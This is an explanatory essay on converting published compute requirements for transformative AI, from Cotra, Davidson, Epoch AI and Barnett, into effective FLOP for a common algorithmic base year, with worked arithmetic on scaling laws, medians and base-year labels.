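# Normalizing AI compute-requirement estimates to a common algorithmic base year

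## Why an estimate in FLOP needs a year attached

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform while training an AI model. Several well-known forecasts of advanced AI start from an estimate of how much training compute would suffice for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They then estimate when some developer will be able to afford that amount, which is called the compute requirement. The requirement depends on the training methods available, because better methods get the same result from less arithmetic. Each compute requirement therefore assumes the algorithms of a particular year, and requirements for different years can't be compared directly, even when all are given in FLOP. Normalizing them means restating them all for the algorithms of one year.

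### Training, FLOP and scaling laws

A neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, start out random. During training, the network processes a great many examples, and its parameters are adjusted after each batch to make right answers more likely. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, which summarizes one of the forecasts below for lay readers, describes this process as "a massive amount of trial-and-error". Every trial requires arithmetic, and larger networks and harder tasks require more of it.

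A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a whole training run, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or, by analogy, a brain. Totals for large models are so big that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 2 OOM is a factor of 100. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Two years later, Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, which is 1.4 OOM more.

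A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how large a model's errors will be from the resources that went into training it. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, work with a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is a floor that no amount of training can get the loss below. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so the formula relates loss to compute. Each further OOM of compute lowers the loss by a smaller but predictable amount. The constants A, B, α and β come from one set of models and one dataset. They may change if the training method changes, so the scaling law also needs a year attached.

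### The same result from less arithmetic

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods that reduce the computation needed to reach a given performance. The cleanest example comes from image recognition, where a network called AlexNet set a new standard in 2012 on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories. Hernandez and Brown (2020) took the leading open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one only until it matched AlexNet's score, and recorded how many FLOP that took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times fewer than AlexNet, according to a summary that Scott Alexander reprints in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Faster or cheaper chips cannot explain any of this reduction, because the target score was fixed and the comparison was in operations.

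A fall in training cost can reflect better hardware as well as better algorithms. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) carries a note by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who beat the 2019 test score of OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73. The original run cost about $43,000. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, while Karpathy used eight much newer Nvidia chips for three hours. Because the 600-fold fall in cost combines both kinds of improvement, a forecaster who already counts cheaper hardware separately cannot use it as a measure of algorithmic progress.

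The gain also appears when training compute is held fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the two models took the same amount of compute to train. Anson Ho discusses this pair in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Ho describes a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. The size of that shift is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

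Ho warns that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. He also thinks it is oversimplified to treat progress as a sideways shift of the curve, because that assumes the gain is the same for small and large training runs. That simplification is still good enough for defining the units.

### Physical FLOP, effective FLOP and the base year

Physical FLOP are the operations that the hardware performs. Effective FLOP are the physical FLOP that the same result would have taken with the algorithms of a fixed earlier year, called the base year. The base year's algorithms define the unit, so a "2020-FLOP" is one FLOP performed with 2020 algorithms.

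*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the round-number example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. At that rate, the same 2025 training run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP can be described as either 10²⁶ 2025-FLOP or 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP.

Requirements convert by the same rule. On Davidson's illustrative figure, an estimate that TAI would take 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP is equivalent to an estimate of 10²⁹ 2025-FLOP, because each 2025-FLOP is equivalent to ten 2020-FLOP. Economists similarly restate old prices in today's money, except that a dollar buys less over time, while a FLOP achieves more as algorithms improve.

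Adjusting an estimate to a base year assumes that better ideas act like extra compute. Davidson's framework explicitly supposes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such forecasts, expected a change of paradigm that nobody could express as a multiplier on compute, much as no budget would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. Alexander judged in 2026 that no such shift had come and that effective FLOP had proved a workable measure of progress so far. That is decent evidence for using the unit across a few years, but weaker evidence for using it at amounts of compute many OOM beyond anything anyone has tried.

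### From a requirement to a date

A compute requirement alone does not give a date. For that a forecaster needs a second quantity, the effective compute that the largest training run will have in each future year. Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the first two terms gives physical FLOP, and the third converts physical FLOP into effective FLOP of the base year. Since the terms multiply, their growth rates add when measured in OOM per year. The forecast date is the year when the supply of effective FLOP passes the requirement.

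Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model puts the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million and hardware at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP. With 2023 as the base year, algorithmic efficiency in 2023 is 1 by definition, so effective compute is also about 2.4 × 10²⁵ 2023-FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that TAI requires 10³⁰ 2023-FLOP. The gap is then 4.6 OOM. If spending, hardware and algorithms together add one OOM a year, the gap closes in under five years. If they add half an OOM a year, it closes in about nine.

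Forecasters also cap growth, since it cannot continue forever. Epoch AI limits spending to a share of gross world product and has algorithmic progress level off at a maximum. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI draws thousands of values at random from plausible ranges and runs the model repeatedly. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which supply has passed the requirement by that year.

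A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress in two equivalent ways. One is to hold the requirement fixed in base-year units and multiply the supply by algorithmic progress, as in the product above. The other is to keep the supply in physical FLOP and reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve. Both give the same crossing date. But if the requirement assumes one year's algorithms and the supply is measured in another year's units, the comparison will be off by however much algorithms improved between those years.

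The algorithmic term is easy to underrate because it has no price or factory output to track. Reviewing the best-known forecast of this kind, Alexander concludes that its slow assumed rate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error in its predicted date, and that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast close to current expectations.

### Three estimates

That forecast is the biological anchors report, a draft that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from the human brain, as a proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. But there is no single answer to how much computation went into "training" a brain. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report lists six hypotheses. One counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, and another counts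 only what a single brain does between birth and the age of 32. A third imagines a model with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three, which carry most of the weight, imagine a neural network of ordinary design scaled up to about the brain's processing power. For these Cotra uses a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person takes in per second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before it becomes clear whether a change to the model helped or hurt. KPᵅ, which comes from a scaling law, is the number of such horizons that a model with P parameters needs to learn from. The three network hypotheses differ only in H. Cotra weights all six hypotheses and combines them into one probability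 distribution. The brain was the same in 1980 as in 2020, but the estimates depend on the date because they use Cotra's judgement of how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 were compared with the brain, as well as ratios and scaling laws taken from the networks of that time.

Barnett and Besiroglu, both at Epoch AI, estimate the requirement without using the brain. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett named their method the Direct Approach because it goes straight from scaling laws to a requirement. A scaling law predicts how far a language model's loss will lie above the floor E for a given amount of compute. That distance measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text, and the smaller it is, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's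 play from another grandmaster's, and nearly all games end sooner, then the program must play at about grandmaster level. For TAI, they require text that an expert could not reliably tell from human work over roughly the length of a scientific paper, and they correct for human judges being slower than an ideal statistician. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". The reverse does not hold, since a program can be superb at Go and play nothing like a person, so they present their result as a soft upper bound. The estimate's date comes from the scaling law, and Epoch AI's forecasting model states the requirement for 2023 algorithms.

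Davidson's Full Takeoff Model instead estimates how long the world would have between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It takes its compute requirement from Cotra's distribution, in 2020 algorithms, so it adds no independent evidence about how much compute is enough. Its new reasoning is on the supply side and draws on growth economics. Cotra and Epoch AI extend past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, while Davidson simulates an economy in which AI that already does part of the work speeds up research on chips and software and raises output, which pays for larger training runs and more capable AI. Davidson's target is artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. This is not quite the same as TAI, and converting units doesn't remove the difference.

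Suppose one author estimates that TAI would take 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and another estimates 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which is where Barnett centers his distribution in a comment under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. The two figures differ by 3 orders of magnitude, but the size of the actual disagreement depends on how much algorithms improved between 2020 and 2023. If they improved tenfold, 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is equivalent to 10³⁴ FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and the gap is 2 orders of magnitude. If they improved a thousandfold, the two estimates are the same.

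## Finding the base year and unit of each published estimate

Converting an estimate requires its figure and its base year. The statistic and the target also matter, because they decide whether two converted figures are comparable at all. A median and an upper bound answer different questions, and AI that can do every cognitive task probably takes more compute than AI that transforms the economy. For the main estimates, these details are:

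| Estimate | Figure (FLOP) | Statistic | Target | Base year and where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, six hypotheses | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ | Lowest and highest of six medians | TAI | 2020, in the title and text of Part 3 |
| Cotra, combined | 3 × 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | Overall median | TAI | 2020, in the same place |
| Davidson | 10³⁶ | Median | AGI | 2020 in Davidson's summary, 2022 on the model's website |
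| Epoch AI, Direct Approach before adjustment | about 5 × 10³⁴ | Soft upper bound | TAI | 2023 in a footnote, 2022 in a formula |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach after adjustment | about 10³² | Central estimate | TAI | 2023 in a footnote, 2022 in a formula |
| Barnett, first figure | 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ | Central range | TAI | 2022, beside the figure |
| Barnett, May 2023 | 10³² | Center of a distribution | TAI | 2023, beside the figure |

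Cotra and Epoch AI publish their combined distributions as curves, so their overall figures in the table are partly calculated from the inputs they state.

### Medians behind the curves

The medians of the six hypotheses in Cotra's biological anchors report differ by up to 13 orders of magnitude, so a figure from the report means little without the name of its hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Median (2020-FLOP) | Weight |
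|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one brain | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

The range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ covers only the network hypotheses, which have 65% of the weight. The effective horizon, H in Cotra's formula, accounts for most of that range. Its median is 32 subjective seconds in the short version, about nine subjective hours in the medium version and about a year in the long one. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty in these estimates.

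The weights allow a quick check on the overall median. Hypotheses with lower medians than the medium-horizon network hold 35% of the weight, and the possibilities above it also hold 35%. If the distributions did not overlap, the overall median would be exactly the medium-horizon figure, 3 × 10³⁴, but they do overlap, so it could be somewhat higher or lower. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in Astral Codex Ten, puts the median at 10³⁵, half an OOM higher, which is good agreement for a distribution this wide.

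The median depends on how the reader treats the last row. Cotra's timeline calculation assumes that TAI will not arrive this century if even the evolution hypothesis underestimates the compute required. Dropping that row's 10% and rescaling the rest lowers the median by roughly half an OOM or more.

The 10³⁵ median depends even more on Cotra's judgment in 2020, and it isn't an experimental result. She set the weights from the top down, starting with a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution hypothesis or less would be enough. She then gave 80% to the long-horizon network or something needing less compute, but wrote that she could see how someone might put this closer to a third. That person's overall median would probably be above 10³⁸.

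Finding a median for the Direct Approach takes more arithmetic. An internal poll at Epoch AI gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the amount of text a human judge must read to reliably tell a model from an expert. The median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of an average scientific paper. In its middle case, Epoch AI assumes that a human judge needs 53 times as much text as an ideal statistician, who would therefore need about 400 tokens.

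Suppose that "reliably" means with 90% confidence. A judge who starts undecided then needs on average 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76, units of evidence. Each token supplies an amount of evidence equal to the gap between the model's loss L and the floor E. For the evidence to take 400 tokens to build up, the gap must be

L − E = 1.76 / 400 ≈ 0.0044

The scaling law then gives the compute needed to close the gap that far. With Epoch AI's central constants (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the solution that uses the least compute is a model with 1.8 × 10¹⁵ parameters trained on 4.7 × 10¹⁸ tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with an early reader's estimate, made by eye, that Epoch AI's curve peaks at around 10³⁵.

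This median is sensitive to its inputs and accurate to within an OOM at best. With these constants, a text ten times longer requires about 6.5 OOM more compute, so the 80% interval for text length alone gives a range of roughly 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Requiring the judge to be 95% confident instead of 90% lowers the answer by more than an OOM, because the judge then has to read more before deciding, so a worse model can pass. The factor of 53 comes from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input.

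### Shrinking an upper bound

The 5 × 10³⁴ is still a soft upper bound. Epoch AI wanted a central estimate, so at the end of July 2023 it changed the model to allow for this. It now scales the distribution by 5/7 around the point 10²⁵. The scaling applies to exponents, so that a requirement of 10ˣ FLOP becomes 10ʸ FLOP, where

y = 25 + (5/7) × (x − 25)

Under this rule 10³² becomes 10³⁰, and 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. The central figure of 5 × 10³⁴ comes down to just under 10³².

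The fixed point, 10²⁵ FLOP, was about the size of the largest training run at the time. This choice is useful because no requirement above that size can end up below it, in the range where developers had already trained models without getting TAI.

The ratio of 5/7 is a judgment. Epoch AI argues that the bound is probably at most a few OOM too high, provided that models trained to predict text remain the dominant approach. The adjustment fits this argument in the middle of the distribution, where it removes 2.8 OOM, but it removes 4.6 OOM at 10⁴¹ and less than one at 10²⁸. It is not obvious why the method would overestimate by more when its estimate is larger. However, a proportional cut narrows a very wide distribution, which may be enough to justify it.

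The order of shrinking and changing the base year matters, because a change of base year takes the same number of OOM off every value, while the 5/7 rule takes more off the large ones. If someone first converts an estimate to a later base year, lowering it by one OOM, and then shrinks it around 10²⁵, the conversion lowers the final answer by only 5/7 of an OOM. The shrinking should come first because the fixed point refers to a real training run with the methods of its day.

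Figures taken from Epoch AI's model before the end of July 2023 are upper bounds, and later ones are central estimates. In August 2023 Epoch AI also fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small share of simulations.

Epoch AI and Cotra each made a separate correction because TAI had not yet arrived. Cotra reasoned that if a few million dollars of compute were enough, some company would already have spent it. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. She also reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, by less for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon distribution lost about 10%, and the others lost very little.

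Epoch AI's version treats the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow towards the required size. It then updates on eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵, none of which produced TAI. This lowers the probability of small compute requirements, so the median of the full distribution should be somewhat higher than the central inputs alone imply.

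The units in this step are slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI states the requirement for 2023 algorithms but counts older runs by the FLOP their hardware performed. A 2020 run equals fewer 2023-FLOP than that, so its failure to produce TAI rules out slightly less than the update assumes. The effect is probably minor, because most of the evidence comes from the largest and most recent run.

### Transformative AI and AGI

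Only Davidson estimates the compute for AGI rather than TAI. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, AGI must be able to perform cognitive tasks "readily", meaning that organizations could profitably use it for a task within a year if they made it a priority. The tasks include the mental parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a problem.

Davidson's interactive model adds one OOM to the requirement because, according to a note in the model, TAI is a lower bar than full automation. If Cotra's median is 10³⁵, the added OOM explains Davidson's 10³⁶.

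Davidson's summary seems to contradict this explanation. His model has a median AGI date of 2043, ten years before Cotra's, "despite using the same distribution over AGI training requirements". He adds in a footnote that Cotra's framework can also forecast AGI, although its explicit target is TAI. Taken literally, these statements mean that he used her numbers unchanged. That would make his median requirement about 10³⁵, but he repeatedly gives 10³⁶. Most likely, Davidson kept the shape of Cotra's distribution, moved all of it up by one OOM, and still called it the same. Even with that correction, his model reaches its target ten years before hers, although his target is harder.

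Comparing Davidson with the others on TAI therefore requires removing the extra OOM and using 10³⁵. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* in effect does the opposite by treating Cotra's 10³⁵ as the requirement for human-level AI that can do every job. That is harmless in an essay about orders of magnitude, but it would create or hide a one-OOM difference in a table of converted estimates.

Davidson's best-guess scenario also contains a lower threshold, which is easy to confuse with a TAI estimate. AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, takes 10³² effective FLOP. Barnett gives the same number for TAI. Davidson thinks AI able to automate those tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, but in his scenario AGI takes 4 OOM more effective FLOP.

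Even among estimates labeled TAI, the definitions differ slightly. Barnett dates TAI to the first year in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or in which fewer than a billion people remain alive. He defines the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before, assuming that nobody acts to delay TAI. Cotra defines it as the minimum compute that would suffice. Developers may well use more than the minimum, so Barnett's definition can give a larger number for the same belief about how hard TAI is to achieve.

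### Which year's algorithms

Cotra's base year, 2020, is the easiest to establish. It is in the title of the part of her report that derives the requirement, and she writes that the final distribution is conditional on 2020 architectures and algorithms. She adds that distributions for later years would put more probability on small amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, also uses 2020 when it states the question.

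The base year affects some of Cotra's hypotheses more than others. To allow for the inefficiency of 2020 architectures, she gave the hypothetical network 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for a brain. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in 2020 networks to estimate that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. For the lifetime hypothesis, she began with 10²⁴ FLOP for 32 years of brain activity and multiplied by 1,000, partly because GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

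The evolution hypothesis depends much less on the base year. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, and used the result, 10⁴¹ FLOP, as her median. She thought programmers could improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations, but did not lower the median to reflect this, partly because she might have underestimated evolution's computation in other ways.

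Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP estimate has been published with two conflicting base years, 2020 and 2022. His summary and his post about the study, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, both give the base year as 2020. But *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the interactive model, labels the same median "using 2022 algorithms". Epoch AI, which programmed the model for Davidson, also used 2022. Its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the requirement for the model's more aggressive setting in "2022 FLOP".

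*Monte Carlo analysis* and Davidson's summary give the same figures for the time from 20% to 100% automation: 0.8 years at the 10th percentile, 2.9 at the median and 12.5 at the 90th. They evidently describe the same simulations under different labels, which suggests that nobody converted the estimate from 2020 to 2022 before running them.

The median alone is not enough to tell which label is right. Davidson assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, so two years of progress improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.7. Converted to 2022 algorithms at that rate, 10³⁶ becomes about 6 × 10³⁵, which still rounds to 10³⁶. The difference would be easier to notice if algorithms improved faster.

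The better base year for Davidson's estimate is 2020, because he defines effective compute by reference to 2020 algorithms and his distribution comes from Cotra, who used that year. The only sources for the 2022 label are the website and the announcement, and neither includes a reason for the change.

The Direct Approach has a similar problem, one year wide. In a footnote, Epoch AI describes the requirement as the effective FLOP needed "with 2023 algorithms", and it also measures the cap on future algorithmic progress relative to 2023. But the formula for algorithmic progress in the appendix, leaving out the cap, is

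progress by year t = 10^(r × (t − 2022))

where r is the yearly improvement in OOM. This equals 1 in 2022, which makes 2022 the base year. By 2023 the formula has already credited the supply of compute with a year of progress, worth a factor of about 2.3 at Epoch AI's median values.

The 2022 in the formula could be a mistake. Epoch AI also labels the starting value for spending with the subscript 2022, but describes it as the most anyone could spend on a training run in 2023. The year numbering may be off by one throughout the simulation.

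The 2022 scaling law is stronger evidence for a 2022 base year. Its constants describe training methods from 2022 or earlier, and the calculation that leads to 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP does not update them. Barnett also gave the method's results for 2022 algorithms. The unadjusted figure is therefore in 2022-FLOP, despite the footnote.

The adjusted figure is harder to date, because the 5/7 ratio is a judgment Epoch AI made in 2023. It seems reasonable to follow the footnote and record 2023, with 2022 as the alternative. The possible error is one year of algorithmic progress, which is much less than the uncertainty in the estimate itself.

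Barnett's personal figures all assume 2022 algorithms, but some are upper bounds and one is a central estimate. When he first presented the method, he thought 10⁴⁰ FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound and gave 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP as his central estimate. In May 2023 he wrote that the method gave significant evidence for an upper bound of about 10³⁵ FLOP, which already allowed for scientific writing being harder to learn than ordinary internet text.

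His own distribution in May 2023 was centered near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, because he had taken a few orders of magnitude off the upper bound to get a best guess. Its standard deviation was about 3 orders of magnitude, so if the exponent follows a normal distribution, roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP.

Barnett's central estimate hardly changed, although he appears to have settled on the lower half of his earlier range. Part of the apparent drop comes from the change of base year from 2022 to 2023. In the discussion under his May article, he estimated that one 2023-FLOP was worth about two 2022-FLOP. The midpoint of his earlier range on a log scale is about 3 × 10³² 2022-FLOP, or 1.6 × 10³² 2023-FLOP.

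## What "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" can mean

The phrase "2020 algorithms" is ambiguous even when an estimate's base year is clear. Nobody in 2020 had anything close to 10³⁵ FLOP, so nobody knows what that year's methods would have done with it. A forecaster has to imagine the experiment and decide what the researchers in it may change, whose methods they start from, and which improvements count as algorithms. These decisions can change an estimate more than the one- or two-year discrepancies between published base-year labels do.

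### Time to learn

On the strictest reading, researchers take the code that trained GPT-3, enlarge the network and train it with no other changes. Hardly anyone means this, because a run many orders of magnitude larger would need new settings and a lot of debugging. Davidson interprets the requirement more generously, giving the experts of 2020 about two to five years to learn how to use the new computation.

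Some allowance of this kind is necessary, but it doesn't specify what the experts may discover in the meantime. In the five years after 2020, researchers went from GPT-3 to models that reason at length before answering. If the imagined experts may also do ordinary research, an estimate labeled 2020 describes the algorithms of 2022 to 2025.

How much this matters depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. At the pace Davidson assumes, two years of progress amount to a factor of 1.7 and five years to a factor of 4. Scott Alexander uses a later Epoch AI figure of about threefold a year in Astral Codex Ten. At that pace, two years amount to a factor of 9 and five years to a factor of 243, or 2.4 OOM. The imagined experts might even do better than the real ones, since they could run experiments that no real lab could afford.

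Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, interprets the phrase more strictly. He takes the claim to be that some enormous amount of compute would produce TAI with 2020 algorithms, given the right data and enough engineering to use the compute well. The engineers may tune hyperparameters (settings chosen before a run, such as how fast the parameters change), but they may not invent anything as new as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models.

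Shah's line is clear in extreme cases but less clear in intermediate ones. In one intermediate case, Hoffmann and colleagues kept the transformer in 2022 but changed the balance between model size and the amount of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the 2022 scaling law, with the constants Epoch AI uses, a model with 7.5 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about a fifth of the compute.

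Is that a 2020 algorithm? For Shah it is presumably tuning. The saving was then available in 2020, and a conversion from 2020 to 2022 should leave it out. Someone who takes "2020 algorithms" to mean the way people actually trained models in 2020 should include it. The two conversions differ by 0.7 OOM because of one discovery that involved no new architecture. (The saving would also be a different size for a much larger model.)

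The same distinction determines which of Cotra's hypotheses concern 2020 algorithms. Shah counts all three neural network hypotheses, even the one with the year-long horizon. He thinks whether the evolution hypothesis counts depends on how researchers rerun evolution. A simulated world full of neural networks would count if the researchers train them by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Randomly mutating a DNA-like recipe for building brains and keeping whatever works would not count.

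The genome hypothesis is the hardest to fit. Cotra's ordinary network performs about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, and she puts typical networks between 0.1 and 1,000. The human genome holds roughly 750 million bytes, so a model with that many parameters and the same processing power would perform about 13 million. Cotra points out that an architecture with few parameters and a lot of computation is possible in theory, but finding one that learns general skills sounds much more like inventing the transformer than tuning it. So on Shah's reading, 10% of the weight in Cotra's 2020 distribution arguably belongs to algorithms that didn't exist in 2020.

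### Whose methods

The best published method is the easiest standard to check. Hernandez and Brown used it for their comparison with AlexNet and did little tuning of their own, so their trend describes what an outsider could have downloaded each year.

A leading lab's private methods may be ahead of the published literature. A one-year lead would cut compute requirements by a further factor of 3 at Epoch AI's rate of progress, or 1.3 at Davidson's. Only a change in the lead affects a conversion between two years, because a constant lead shifts both equally. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in some detail in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's architecture, dataset and training method when it released the model in 2023, so the published record probably understates progress between those years. If the lead grew from nothing to a full year in that time, a conversion based on published methods would be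 too small by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Cotra's standard is somewhere in between. She imagines scaling up the architectures of the largest networks of the time. Only a few labs had built such networks, but the designs were mostly public. Davidson's "experts of 2020" could include people who knew things they hadn't published.

The Direct Approach has a much narrower standard. Its "2022 algorithms" are the particular transformers that Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained, on the text that the team had collected. This makes the unit precise, but also fragile. When the compute is split in the best way between parameters and data, the requirement grows as the target gap between the model's loss and the floor shrinks:

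compute ∝ (1/gap)^(1/α + 1/β) = (1/gap)^6.5

The exponents on the constants A and B add up to the same value. If a cleaner dataset or a slightly better architecture lowered both constants by 10%, the compute requirement would fall by half. A 10% reduction would not be a breakthrough, and two competent teams working in the same year could easily differ by that much.

### Data, post-training and thinking time

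The word "algorithm" suggests the network's design and the rule for updating its parameters. Models have also improved since 2020 because developers gave them better data, trained them further after the main training run and let them compute for longer when answering. Whether a conversion should include these improvements depends on what the original estimate assumed.

Shah assumes the 2020 researchers have whatever data they need. Cotra likewise treats datasets as a separate possible bottleneck, which might delay TAI even after the compute becomes affordable. An estimate that already assumes suitable data shouldn't be reduced again because data improved later. But the Direct Approach has the quality of one 2022 dataset built into its constants, so better data does lower its requirement, and a single conversion factor can't be right for both kinds of estimate.

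The usual count of a model's training FLOP can also miss compute that contributed to its data. When a small model is trained on text generated by a larger one, the count leaves out the larger model's training. The small model's algorithms then look more efficient than they are, because part of its ability came from the larger model's training compute.

Post-training is the further training that turns a general predictor of text into a useful assistant. Much of it was already available in 2020. To show how a model might take over customer service calls, Cotra describes training it on internet text and then training it further, or fine-tuning it, on call transcripts. People would rate its performance, a second model would learn to predict their ratings, and the first would learn by trial and error to get higher ratings. OpenAI made ChatGPT in broadly this way in 2022. A 2020 base year should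 therefore include this sort of post-training, but not later refinements.

Thinking time is harder to account for. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They get better results by using more computation on each question, but all of the compute requirements here count only training. Since developers can now trade training computation for computation per question, a training requirement is incomplete unless it states how much computation the finished model may use on each question.

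Davidson mostly sets aside the cost of running AI and asks only whether it can do a task, because he estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that renting as much computing power as a human brain costs about $10 an hour, and he expects the price to fall. He acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. If that expense has no limit, a smaller model that thinks for a very long time might meet his definition of AGI, and the training requirement would be lower than for a model that has to work at human speed and cost no more than a human's wage.

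Cotra's formula could account for thinking time through its assumed rate of forward passes, which are runs of the input through the whole network. She needed this rate to convert computation to parameters, and chose 0.1 to 10 passes per second based on how fast people speak, read and react and how often synapses fire. A language model produces one token per pass, and a reasoning model may make thousands of passes before it gives a short answer, so its pass rate no longer corresponds to the speed of speech.

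Suppose the model makes 100 times as many passes per subjective second and performs the same total computation. Each pass must then use 1/100 as much computation, so the model has about 1/100 as many parameters, and Cotra's formula gives a training requirement 100ᵅ times smaller. She expected some pressure toward smaller models that make more passes, since models with fewer parameters need less data. The formula does not show whether 100 passes through a small network are as good as one pass through a large one.

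In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that this matters little for Cotra's forecast. He says the arrival of test-time compute, another name for thinking time, caused a kink in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but Cotra wasn't measuring task length, and the kink is probably too small to show up among so many orders of magnitude. That is fair for a forecast that has to get from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. It is less reassuring for a conversion across three to five years, because the whole factor may be only one or two orders of magnitude, and thinking time could account for a good part of it.

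The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which took the same compute to train, has this problem because OpenAI gave the newer model better data and far more post-training, and it reasons before it answers. A conversion factor taken from this pair would suit an estimate that assumed 2020 data, 2020 post-training and no reasoning before answering. None of the three main estimates assumes exactly that.

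### When no amount of compute is enough

Perhaps 2020 algorithms could not have produced TAI with any amount of compute. In that case, there is no 2020-FLOP requirement to divide by a conversion factor, so this method can't give a requirement for 2023.

Yudkowsky thought this likely. In his 2021 critique of Cotra's report, he suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the usual way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He compared Cotra with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had predicted human-level AI from the date when computers would match the brain's processing power. Yudkowsky argued that even if Moravec was right about the biology, he didn't know that this much compute would produce human-level AI.

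Other critics noticed that the exchange rate has the same problem. If 2020 methods run into sharply diminishing returns, no reasonable number of 2020-FLOP can match what later methods achieve, so the question of how many 2020-FLOP a run is worth has no useful answer either.

A scaling law shows how this could happen. Suppose an old method and a new one have the same constants, except that the old method's loss floor is slightly higher. The table gives the extra compute the old method needs to match the new one at two losses. The first is about GPT-3's loss, 0.3 above the new method's floor, and the second is the Direct Approach's central target, 0.0044 above it.

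| Old method's floor is higher by | Extra compute at GPT-3's loss | Compute at the TAI target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 5 times as much |
| 0.002 | 4% | 50 times as much |
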